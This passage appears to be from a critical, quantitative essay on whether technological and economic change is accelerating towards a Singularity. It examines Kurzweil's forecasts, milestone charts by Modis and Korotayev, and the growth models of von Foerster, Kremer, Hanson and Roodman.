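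In the comments under the 2005 post, one reader pointed out that an exponential does have a natural scale, its doubling time. But the doubling time is the same at every date, so it can't single out a year. Another reader defended the knee by defining it as the point at which a technology starts to affect most people's daily lives, as the internet did sometime in the 1990s. He conceded that this "eludes formalism". Kurzweil's reply to Kelly, which uses the Arpanet as an example, rests on the same idea.

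Kurzweil's parable of the lake does have a threshold of this kind. Lily pads double every few days, and they cover less than 1% of the water when the owner leaves on holiday. Seven doublings later they have covered the whole lake and killed the fish. The owner could have worked out how little time was left because he knew the size of the lake. Nobody knows the corresponding size for technical progress as a whole, and the lilies also stop spreading once they reach the shore.

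Superexponential growth would allow another kind of threshold, such as the year when the percentage growth rate passes 10%, but Kurzweil didn't specify one in his statement about the early stages.

### Can the trend be extended?

Nordmann doubted that technological change had accelerated. He compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power and antibiotics, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann was born in 1956 and felt the main change he had witnessed was the information age.

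He then argued that even if technology had accelerated, this was no reason to extrapolate the trend. Moore's law worked so well partly because chip makers adopted it as their plan and spent heavily to fulfil it, and no such plan governs biology or the study of the brain. In 2002, people with a brain-machine interface could send a computer 2 bits a minute, and four years later they could send 40. At that rate of growth, communication from the brain would be as fast as speech by 2020. But users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and the trend in speeds doesn't show how to remove that obstacle.

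Some readers made good points in their replies to Nordmann's article. One listed many changes since 1957, including magnetic resonance imaging, satellite navigation and email. Another remarked that the article's illustrated timeline depended on which inventions the magazine had chosen and how large it had drawn them, though the first reader's list was also selective. The first reader also noted that past acceleration is only supporting evidence, since the real question is whether people can build an AI that improves itself. This argument defends Vinge's Singularity against Nordmann's objection, but it is a weaker defense of Kurzweil's, which he defined by the pace of change.

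In his 2006 reply to Kelly, Kurzweil wrote that one may extend a straight line only on a chart with a linear scale for years and a logarithmic vertical scale, and only after checking that there are methods which can sustain the growth without saturating. This rule partly answers Nordmann on computing, because engineers can list and examine the candidates to replace today's chips. It is much less useful for progress as a whole, for which Kurzweil relied on a chart of milestones and on figures for how quickly new devices spread.

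### The forecasts for 2009

We can test Kurzweil's view without defining a unit of progress by checking his dated forecasts. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In October 2010 he reviewed 147 forecasts for 2009 and marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong was dissatisfied with the ratings he had found online and organised his own. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, he reports that he first judged ten randomly chosen forecasts himself, finding five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. He then recruited nine volunteers to score 172 forecasts as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. A separate group did the same on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earn points for good works.

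In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with the book's forecasts for that year divided into 105 statements. Slashdot reports that 34 assessors returned 3,078 judgments. They called 12% of the forecasts true and 52% plainly false.

| Assessment | Forecasts | True (including weakly or "essentially") | Undecided or partly true | False (including weakly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
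| Armstrong's nine volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil's high score depends heavily on how he interpreted his own forecasts. He had forecast that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and marked this correct partly because people carried iPods and phones in their pockets. He had also forecast that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and counted music players and cameras as portable computers. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Is Kurzweil's Future Arriving*, he defended his forecast of eyeglass displays that project images into the eye by noting that some existed and that he had not said they would be common.

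Even the number of forecasts is a matter of judgment. Rennie, in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, cites an earlier self-assessment in which Kurzweil counted 108 forecasts in the same book and marked 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. Someone who splits sentences more finely can count more correct forecasts. Armstrong's list counted "intelligent roads are in use" separately from the remark that local roads would still be mostly conventional, and one of his assessors marked the first false and the second true.

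The outside scores have weaknesses too. Several forecasts depended on the same hardware trends, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the instructions for the second round, told assessors to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as a success. There was also no rival forecaster to compare Kurzweil with. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". That judgement seems about right, although nobody has worked out what score to expect by chance.

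Kurzweil forecast that by 2009 accelerating returns would have brought continued economic expansion, with falling prices spreading beyond computers, but by then the world was in a deep recession. The New Atlantis, drawing on a review by Alex Knapp in Forbes, singled out this forecast. Its failure matters more than its share of the total because Kurzweil derived the forecast directly from his law.

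### What late forecasts say about the rate

Kurzweil defended the 12 "essentially correct" forecasts by saying that they would come true within a year or two, and that he had specified decades rather than specific years. He had forecast a 20-petaflop supercomputer for 2009. The fastest machine of late 2010 was nearly eight times slower, but IBM was building a 20-petaflop machine and planned to have it running in 2012. A critic had exaggerated in calling the forecast "wildly, laughably wrong".

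He made the same point about his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil asked whose vision of the future would have been correct if a machine passed in 2033 and Kapor won the money. He is right that his critics usually expected such things centuries later or never. A four-year error hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether a technology is possible.

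They matter a great deal for the claimed *rate*. Suppose Kurzweil judged correctly in 1999 how much progress each forecast needed, and calculated its date by assuming that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate had instead stayed at its 1999 level, the forecasts would have come true in the years shown below.

| Forecast for | Progress needed (years at the 1999 rate) | Comes true without any acceleration in |
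|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 14 | 2013 |
| 2019 | 43 | 2042 |
| 2029 | 101 | 2100 |

So even if progress had not accelerated at all, we should expect forecasts for 2009 to come true only a few years late. Kurzweil surely didn't calculate each forecast this way, but the table shows that ten years is too short to test his doubling rate. The forecasts for 2019 are a better test, and they did considerably worse. This may be because the rate of progress rose more slowly than he claimed, or because forecasts ordinarily get worse as they reach further ahead.

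The same reasoning applies to the bet with Kapor. If the progress that Kurzweil expected by 2029 takes until 2033, the rate of progress will have doubled every 12.5 years instead of every ten. The 21st century would then contain about 4,600 years of progress by the continuous method, less than a third of the earlier figure.

Some of Kurzweil's software forecasts came true late or only just in time. He had expected translating telephones to be in common use by 2009, but conceded that none had been on sale as late as June of that year. A comment added to *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 notes that translation apps for ordinary conversation, reliable speech recognition and glasses with live captions had really arrived only in the previous few years. It adds that trends in the translation and speech software of 1999 would not have predicted them. Neural networks, which Kurzweil had expected to be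 widely used by 2019, had also come into wide use.

His forecasts about hardware and biology did worse. He expected computer chips made of carbon nanotubes by 2019, but they were still not close to arriving in 2020. He also forecast that about $4,000 would buy a computer capable of 20 million billion calculations a second. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a hostile blog post, compared this with an expensive desktop computer that managed 11 trillion. The gap is about 11 doublings, or 11 years if computing power doubles every year and 22 if it doubles every two years. The post used only one machine for the comparison, and a computer built purely for fast arithmetic would have come closer.

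Some of the software Kurzweil forecast arrived roughly on time, while the nanotube chips had not appeared at all. This is hard to reconcile with a single overall rate of progress, because if he had only set the doubling time too short, his forecasts should all be late by a similar amount. Some forecasts also came true late for reasons unrelated to the pace of technology. He had forecast that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely by 2019. This was false that year and became true in many places a few months later, when COVID-19 closed schools and offices.

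## Lists of milestones with shrinking intervals

To argue that progress as a whole was accelerating, Kurzweil relied on lists of milestones, events that an author has picked out as major steps in the history of life or technology. In his 2001 essay, he described how the gaps between such steps had shrunk. The first steps in the evolution of life took billions of years, and those of the Cambrian Explosion took tens of millions. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took people tens of thousands of years. By AD 1000 a paradigm shift took only a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. He also plotted such steps on a chart in the essay, and his 2005 book included several versions of that chart.

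### How to read the chart

Each point on the chart is a milestone. Its horizontal position shows how long ago the milestone happened, and its height shows how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so the stretch from 10 to 100 years ago is as wide as the stretch from one billion to ten billion. The points fall close to a straight line.

If T is the age of a milestone and Δ the wait for the next one, the line has the formula

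Δ = cT, or log Δ = log T + log c

where c is a constant of roughly a half. Milestones 16,000, 8,000, 4,000 and 2,000 years ago would fit it exactly. Each wait is half as long as the one before, so if the pattern continued, infinitely many milestones would have to happen before a fixed date. This is why people read the straight line as acceleration towards that date.

Kurzweil called the pattern exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, showed that it is hyperbolic. He divided one year by each wait to get the number of milestones per year, as the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had done in 2003. He then fitted a curve to the list behind one of Kurzweil's charts:

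milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. The formula gives about one milestone a century in 1829 and one every thousand years in AD 29. On the same axes, an exponential would bend.

On this hyperbola, the rate of milestones takes 64 years to double starting in 1900 and 14.5 years starting in 2000. Kurzweil's claim that the paradigm-shift rate doubles about every decade therefore matches the curve only around 2009.

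### Where the milestones came from

Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists together, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and lists from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History. The lists differ in which events they treat as important and when they date them, so the points form a thick but straight band. Much of this material came from Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster.

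In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) had started with twenty milestones from brainstorming with colleagues, and critics objected that the choice might be biased. He then gathered twelve lists by other people and added one of his own. Only his list and one by the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer directly answered the question of which 25 milestones had mattered most. Boyer's last two entries were human activities devastating the environment and humans disappearing, which Modis left out as futuristic.

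He took 302 dates from the thirteen lists and sorted them into time buckets that were longer for older dates, choosing the widths so that each bucket contained one cluster of dates. The peaks of these clusters became his 28 "canonical" milestones, which run from the Big Bang to a 1995 milestone that combined the internet with the sequencing of the human genome. This method helps create the pattern it is meant to reveal, because if each bucket is twice as long as the next more recent one and each yields one milestone, the gaps between milestones will roughly halve too.

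The chart's most recent milestones matter most for the 2000s, but they have the weakest support. Of the twelve lists by other people, only Sagan's covered the 20th century, and it did so in a single entry. Modis included his own list partly to fill this gap, so the milestones of about 1950 and 1995 were essentially his choice.

### Two curves through the same milestones

Modis wanted to measure how much complexity each milestone had added to the world. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the wait for the next milestone. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important, which gives

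added complexity = constant / Δ

A short wait therefore means a large gain in complexity by definition. He never measured complexity separately.

Modis fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to these values. In the exponential, added complexity grows by a factor of about 2.1 from one milestone to the next, so each interval is a little less than half the previous one. The curve is exponential only when plotted against the milestone's number, and in calendar time it is the hyperbola again. In the logistic, total complexity follows an S-curve, so the amount added per milestone rises to a peak, which Modis put at about 1990, and then falls.

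The logistic fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential. These figures measure how well each curve matches the points, not the probability that the curve is right. The exponential was clearly wrong only at the last point. The milestones of 1900 and 1950 were about 50 years apart, and the next came 45 years later, in 1995, about twice the interval the exponential predicted. So the evidence that change was peaking came largely from one interval, and Modis had chosen the milestones at both ends. He dated the human genome to 1995, but scientists didn't announce a first draft until 2000.

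The two curves give very different dates for the milestones after 1995. These come from Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, a paper first published in 2022:

| Milestone after 1995 | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

In 2002 he had given the first three logistic dates as 2038, 2083 and 2152, because he counted from 2000 instead of from the last milestone. Only the first exponential date falls near 2010.

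Modis also objected on common-sense grounds that the exponential packs all future milestones into less than 26 years, some of them only days apart, so people born in the 1940s could live to see all the change that can ever take place. Like any hyperbola, this curve must break down before its limit, but that doesn't show it had broken down by 1990. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* describes the same data as either the first half of a logistic curve or a run-up to a singularity.

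Modis saw seven smaller S-curves in the data. The last began around the Renaissance and was 90% complete by about 1900. On that reading, the rate of change in the 20th century was high but roughly constant. He drew these curves by eye because each covered too few points for a proper fit.

### How Modis judged the outcome

Modis (2012) already described the milestones predicted by the exponential curve as overdue. The curve implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole 20th century. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update of the original paper, Modis (2020) reported that milestones had been due in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none had appeared. He suggested that the milestone the logistic curve predicted for about 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Modis (2022) raised the count of missing milestones to five,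 writing that there had been many small ones but nothing like the internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a new milestone comparable to the internet. It came 14 years after the first date forecast by the exponential curve and ten years before the first date forecast by the logistic curve, so neither forecast did well.

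Modis judged his own forecast, and the rules left much to his discretion. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), the 2023 milestone covers "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media". But hundreds of millions of people were using social media by 2010. Someone who favored the exponential could have counted social media and smartphones as a separate milestone and dated it to about 2009, exactly when the exponential predicted one. Modis would presumably reply that these were among the small milestones, but he had no measure of size that could settle the matter.

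His later work starts with the domestication of fire and reduces 128 dates to 14 milestones. The dates come from Sagan, from Boyer, from a list he made with a colleague, and from 25 milestones from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two laureates and two other scientists sent one or two suggestions each, and he took their silence about the rest as approval. The dates of early milestones changed a lot between the two studies. In 2002 he dated the emergence of *Homo sapiens* to 555,000 years ago and the domestication of fire to 325,000 years ago. The new list puts fire first, at 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000 years ago.

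The last four intervals in the new list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. They are still shrinking, but not by half each time. Modis concludes that complexity is near its peak and expects the next milestone around 2050, about 27 years after the last one. But under his formula, nobody can calculate what AI has added until that milestone arrives. A major breakthrough in 2035 would more than double AI's share and move the peak. Similarly, nobody in 2010 could have used this method to tell whether change was still accelerating, because the last interval had not ended.

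Modis also uses an analogy from physics to explain why complexity should fall. When someone pours cream into coffee, the two separate layers are easy to describe, and so is the final uniform mixture, but the swirls in between are the hardest to describe. Modis treats society as a similar system, though he concedes that complexity cannot always be equated with the growth of disorder. Even if the analogy is sound, it implies only that complexity must peak at some time, not that the peak should come in 1990 or 2023 rather than thousands of years from now.

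### Series that point to a date

Others had calculated where such a series leads before Modis did. The historian Henry Adams tried in 1909 and got 1921 by one calculation and 2025 by another. In his 1983 book *Mindsteps to the Cosmos*, the astronomer Gerald Hawkins listed "mindsteps", irreversible changes in how people see the world, which he linked to inventions such as writing, printing and the telescope. He noticed that the intervals between mindsteps were shrinking and fitted an equation to them. It gave 2021, 2045 and 2051 for the next mindsteps and 2053 for the limit of the series. The three mindsteps fall 32, 8 and 2 years before the limit, so each interval is a quarter of the one before.

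Panov's list has twenty transitions, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He found that each phase was about 2.67 times shorter than the last and that the series converged on 2004. Korotayev fitted his hyperbola to almost the same list and got 2027, two years from his result for Modis's milestones. The dates in the late 2020s are therefore Korotayev's, and nothing notable happened at Panov's own limit. Panov later studied the slowing of scientific and technological growth.

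Korotayev's hyperbola explains 99.9% of the variation in both lists, but most of that variation is the difference between waits of billions of years and waits of decades, and the date of the limit hardly affects the long waits. If the limit moved from 2029 to 2045 and the rest of the formula stayed the same, the calculated wait of more than 5,000 years after the invention of agriculture would grow by only 8 years. The wait after the milestone of 1950 would grow from 38 years to 46, and Modis's actual figure is 45. The date of the limit therefore depends on a handful of recent milestones, which list-makers judge with the least hindsight.

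Taken literally, Korotayev's formula implies about one milestone between 2000 and 2010, and nearly five between 2000 and the start of 2026. He reads its 2029 limit as a sign that the pattern has to end, not that anything will become infinite, and he thinks a long-term slowdown began decades before then. He points out that world population followed a similar hyperbola until the early 1970s and then fell away from it. He kept to this analysis when he republished it in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025).

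### Steady change can look the same

People remember recent events in much more detail than distant ones. A list of milestones made from memory, or from history books that also cover recent events in more detail, will therefore have shrinking gaps between entries even if change was steady.

Suppose that exactly one notable event happened every year for the past 10,000 years. A historian now makes a list and includes each event with a probability of k/T, where T is its age in years and k is a constant. The expected number of listed events between the ages a and b is then

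k × ln(b/a)

This depends only on the ratio of the two ages. If k is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, the historian lists on average one event for every doubling of age. Every second milestone of a typical list looks like this:

| Milestone (years ago) | Wait for the next (years) | log₁₀ of age | log₁₀ of wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 5,120 | 4.01 | 3.71 |
| 2,560 | 1,280 | 3.41 | 3.11 |
| 640 | 320 | 2.81 | 2.51 |
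| 160 | 80 | 2.20 | 1.90 |
| 40 | 20 | 1.60 | 1.30 |

The logarithm of the wait is always 0.30 less than the logarithm of the age, so the points lie on a straight line, as on Kurzweil's chart. The line seems to show acceleration towards the present day, although the rate of events never changed. A historian with the same habits in 1900 would have drawn the same line, with the apparent acceleration leading up to 1900.

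The example can also produce a limit in the future. Historians may hesitate to include very recent events because nobody yet knows how important they will be. If the chance of including an event from T years before 2000 is proportional to 1/(T + 29) instead of 1/T, steady change produces exactly the form of Korotayev's curve, because that event happened T + 29 years before 2029. His fit therefore doesn't distinguish between a limit in 2029 and historians' caution about the recent past.

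Points from a real list can hardly form any other shape. The wait from one milestone to the next can't be longer than the first milestone's age, so no point can lie above the diagonal. A point far below it would require two milestones close together, and Modis would usually have merged those into one cluster. In the list that Korotayev analysed, every wait is between 34% and 90% of the milestone's age. On a chart that spans billions of years, a band of that width looks like a line.

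Change was not steady, since life in 2000 differed from life in 1900 far more than life 100,000 years ago differed from life a century earlier. But the chart would look much the same even if change had been steady, so it can't show how much of the acceleration is real. Measuring that requires figures that don't depend on anyone's memory, such as population estimates, or inventions per head counted by the same standard for every period.

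### Do independent lists answer the objection?

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this problem in 2006 about a list of his own, in which the intervals halved and the dates converged on about 2040. He suspected that human memory and history books may give equal space to stretches of time that grow exponentially longer the further back they go. The most recent decades would then get as much space as the centuries before them, and those centuries as much as several millennia. If so, people in any age could look back and see events appear to speed up towards their own time.

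Kurzweil answered doubts about the choice of events by arguing that independent lists agree. This addresses the suspicion that he picked events to suit his theory, but not Schmidhuber's point, because all the lists' authors lived at about the same time and would have shared a bias towards their own time. The lists were also less independent than their number suggests. Modis wrote that the other twelve had influenced his own, and he supplied the dates for several of them.

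Panov's list is stronger evidence. He and Modis worked without knowing of each other and used entirely different sources, mostly Russian in Panov's case. Only one milestone has roughly the same name and date in both lists. Korotayev had serious doubts about how both men chose and dated their milestones, and he began to take the work seriously only when nearly the same formula fitted both lists. But the two men may have chosen different events with similar spacing simply because they share a way of dividing up the past. Real acceleration could produce the same agreement, so the agreement doesn't favour either explanation.

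Lists written in different periods would make a better test. If the intervals shrink toward a real limit, all the lists should give the same date for it, but if the pattern arises because authors remember recent events better, later lists should give later dates.

| Calculation | List made in | Limit | Years from list to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, first version | 1909 | 1921 | 12 |
| Adams, second version | 1909 | 2025 | 116 |
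| Hawkins | 1983 | 2053 | 70 |
| Modis, exponential | 2002 | 2021 | 19 |
| Panov | 2003 | 2004 | 1 |
| Korotayev, Modis's list | 2002 | 2029 | 27 |
| Korotayev, Panov's list | 2003 | 2027 | 24 |

Five of the seven limits fall within 30 years of when the list was made, as the memory explanation predicts. But four of those five come from lists made in 2002 and 2003, so a real limit in the early 21st century would produce the same pattern. Adams is the only author here who worked much earlier. One of his dates, 1921, was close to his own time, which supports the memory explanation, but the other, 2025, is close to Korotayev's dates, which supports a real limit.

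## World population and output

Population estimates avoid the main weakness of milestone lists, which is that someone has to judge which events are important enough to include. The most precise date anyone has proposed for growth becoming infinite also comes from population estimates.

### Infinity on a Friday in November

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal Science, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and the formula they fitted was

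N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, this is almost the simplest hyperbola. It typically missed the estimates by about 7%. On 13 November 2026 the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and population becomes infinite. Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) reported the result. In early October 2026, with five weeks to go, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, some 200 times the real number.

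The Friday the 13th date was presumably a joke, but the reasoning behind the formula was serious. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as they multiply, following a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that a population of creatures able to communicate might instead grow faster as it gets larger, because its members can form coalitions against nature. The paper gave a margin of 5.5 years either side of the date, which allows for scatter in the estimates but not for population growth departing from the curve.

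In 1960, 66.87 years remained. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 1.79 × 10¹¹ by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion, a little below the true figure of 3.0 billion. In 2010, 16.87 years remained, and the same steps give 10.9 billion, but the true figure was about 7 billion. The table's population figures up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), and the later ones are rounded United Nations estimates.

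| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth per year over the next decade | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 9.3% | 1.2% |

The growth rate of world population fell below the formula's prediction long before population itself did. The rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), and by the 1980s it was clearly too low. But population was already above the predicted level and stayed above it until the mid-1990s. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming* that it was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to doomsday. Anyone who checked the forecast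 that year against population alone would have judged it a success, although the growth rate had been falling for a quarter of a century.

### More people, more ideas, more people

The economist Michael Kremer explained how the coalition idea could work. An invention takes the same effort to make however many people use it, so if everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, technology improves faster in a larger population. Better technology produces more food, and for most of history more food led to more surviving children rather than richer families.

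In his simplest model, output Y depends on technology A and population p, while the amount of land is fixed:

Y = A · p^α

Income per head is then A · p^(α−1). Since α is below 1, each extra person on the same land lowers it. Population grows until income per head has fallen back to some fixed level, which requires p to grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as A. With α at two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. The last assumption is that technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of potential inventors, A′/A = g · p, where g is each person's research productivity. Together these give

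p′/p = [g / (1 − α)] · p

The percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. This is Sandberg's equation with an exponent of 2, so it produces a hyperbola.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Each additional billion people was associated with population growth about half a percentage point faster. Growth averaged less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until AD 1, and 0.073% between AD 1 and 1600, and it had reached 2% by the 1960s.

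Kremer also found something close to a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, the rising sea cut off the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas had cities, elaborate calendars and 0.36 people per square kilometre. The people of mainland Australia were hunters and gatherers. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Leaving out Flinders Island, Kremer put the probability of the other four regions falling in this order by chance at 1 in 24.

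This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only four regions, and a large landmass has other advantages, such as more species to domesticate. The model also underestimated population density in the Americas. With its constant set to match the Old World, it predicted less than a sixth of the density estimated in Kremer's sources.

### When richer families had fewer children

Kremer did not expect the acceleration to last, even without famine or a shortage of room. Technology improves faster as population grows, but there is a limit to how fast people can have children. Technology therefore eventually grows faster than population, and income per head begins to rise. Higher income at first increases the number of surviving children, but beyond a certain level it reduces the number, because parents' time becomes more valuable and they spend more on educating each child. Population growth then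 falls while income continues to rise.

Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures in Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Extra output, including food, no longer led to extra people, and so no longer led to more inventors.

Technology could still accelerate for a while because population was still rising, but how long this could last depends on whether ideas get harder to find. Kremer considered a version of the model, based on work by the economist Charles Jones, in which ideas do get harder to find. In the long run, technology's growth rate is then proportional to the growth rate of population, not to its size. With the figures Kremer thought plausible, technology improves by 2% a year when population grows by 1%. In this version,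 the fall in births since the 1960s is a reason to expect technological progress to slow, unless more people become researchers or machines take over some of the research.

### Hanson's growth phases

Population was a rough measure of what people could do until families began having fewer children as they grew richer. The economist Robin Hanson therefore used world output, building on a series by the economic historian DeLong (1998) that began in one million BC. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson argued that output grew exponentially for a very long time, switched fairly quickly to a much higher rate, and then grew exponentially again, rather than following one smoothly accelerating curve.

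He fitted two versions. One is a sum of exponentials. The other, which he preferred, allows an old and a new way of life to complement or displace each other.

| Phase | Doubling time, simple sum | Began to dominate | Doubling time, preferred version | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
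| Unnamed transition | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The simple sum missed the data by 1.8% on average, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. But the sum has more adjustable constants, so we should expect a closer fit. A better argument for the sum is that when Hanson fitted it only to data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the 20th century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth.

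The preferred version has also matched growth since 2000 less well. It treats the economy of 2000 as still partway through the industrial transition, so growth should have kept accelerating. It gives the old and new ways of life equal weight in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5% a year at that point. In Roodman's data, world output took 19 years to double after 2000, an average of 3.7% a year.

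Hanson had already noted steady growth in the historian Angus Maddison's figures for 1950 to 2003. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, part of IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report, he wrote that the figures gave little support to the idea that innovation and growth had been accelerating recently, and that no particular technology had affected them much. He still expected another jump in the growth rate. Farming had sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold, and a similar jump would make the world economy double every week to every month. He thought the most likely cause was a machine that could replace human labour, since wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he said the article's printed opening was a bit too bold, and that his draft had said only that such a jump *may* come.

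In Hanson's model, a new growth phase starts in a part of the economy that is already growing at something like the new rate but is too small to affect the total. In his worked example, the first visible sign is a 6% rise in the growth rate, so that growth of 3% a year would become 3.2%, a change nobody would notice among ordinary booms and recessions. But if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the speed of growth, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal fluctuations. Two years after that, it might have grown a million-fold. If such a phase had become clearly visible in 2010, it would have been impossible to miss by 2015. A fast-growing sector that was still tiny in 2010 is harder to rule out. Hanson's candidate was computer hardware, which had been doubling every year or two for decades without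 affecting the total.

The evidence for a next phase is thin, because it rests on two earlier transitions, and the hunting phase rests on a couple of very rough population estimates. This evidence does little to constrain the forecast. Hanson's dates for the next transition are 1963, 1976, 1996, 2032, 2066, 2072 or later, depending on the version and on which earlier phase is used as a guide. Roodman adds that a series of ever faster phases would also reach infinity at a finite date if it continued, so the dispute with the hyperbola is partly about how smoothly growth accelerates.

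### Roodman's random histories

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether a smooth curve could survive a proper statistical test. He used world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and a growth equation of the form

growth rate = s · y^B

where y is output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. This is Sandberg's equation again, with φ equal to 1 + B, so any B above 0 leads to infinity at a finite date. In Kremer's model B is 1. Roodman estimated it at 0.55, so that each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%.

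His main innovation was to add random shocks, which hit the economy at every moment. Their effects build up, so a plague can delay everything that follows and an early invention can bring it forward. He ran the model 10,000 times from the same starting point. In a smaller batch of 20 runs, one economy exploded before 3000 BC, while others still had not by AD 5000. Actual history stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, which is a good fit.

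Roodman had hoped that adding randomness to his model would keep output from becoming infinite, but it did not. Starting from the output of 2019, the model puts the chance of no explosion at about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median date for the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, points out that the model gives even odds of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043, whereas conventional forecasts assume 3% or less.

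The figure of 1 in 10⁶⁹ assumes that the equation is correct, so it is not a real-world probability. Roodman tested that assumption by fitting the model to the data before a given date, predicting the next value, and seeing where the real value fell in the range of predictions. If the equation were right, the real values should be spread evenly across that range. Instead, the values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, so growth in the 19th century was much faster than the model predicted from earlier data. The four values since 1990 were all low, so recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

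World output has grown much more slowly than such a curve implies. Near the end of the curve, the growth rate is about 1/[B(T − t)], where T is the date of the explosion. With B at 0.55 and T at 2047, this is 6.5% in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026. Actual growth has been roughly 3% a year in recent years, leaving aside the pandemic slump and rebound. Even that rate overstates the pace of invention, because much of the growth came from China and other poorer countries adopting existing technology.

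Roodman argued that economists have no good explanation for steady growth, and he did not conclude that the acceleration was over. Standard models produce steady growth only if economists assume that something, usually technology or population, grows steadily for reasons outside the model. If output feeds back into everything, including research, growth speeds up or collapses. Past slowdowns also ended in bursts of innovation. This argument is a fair challenge to anyone who expects growth of 2% or 3% a year forever, but it gives no reason to think that the next burst had begun by 2010. Roodman took the fit as evidence of instability more than of a coming boom. When he let economic growth deplete natural resources in his model, explosive growth could lead to a collapse. He considered AI the most plausible cause of a great increase in output.

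### How much do we know about 5000 BC?

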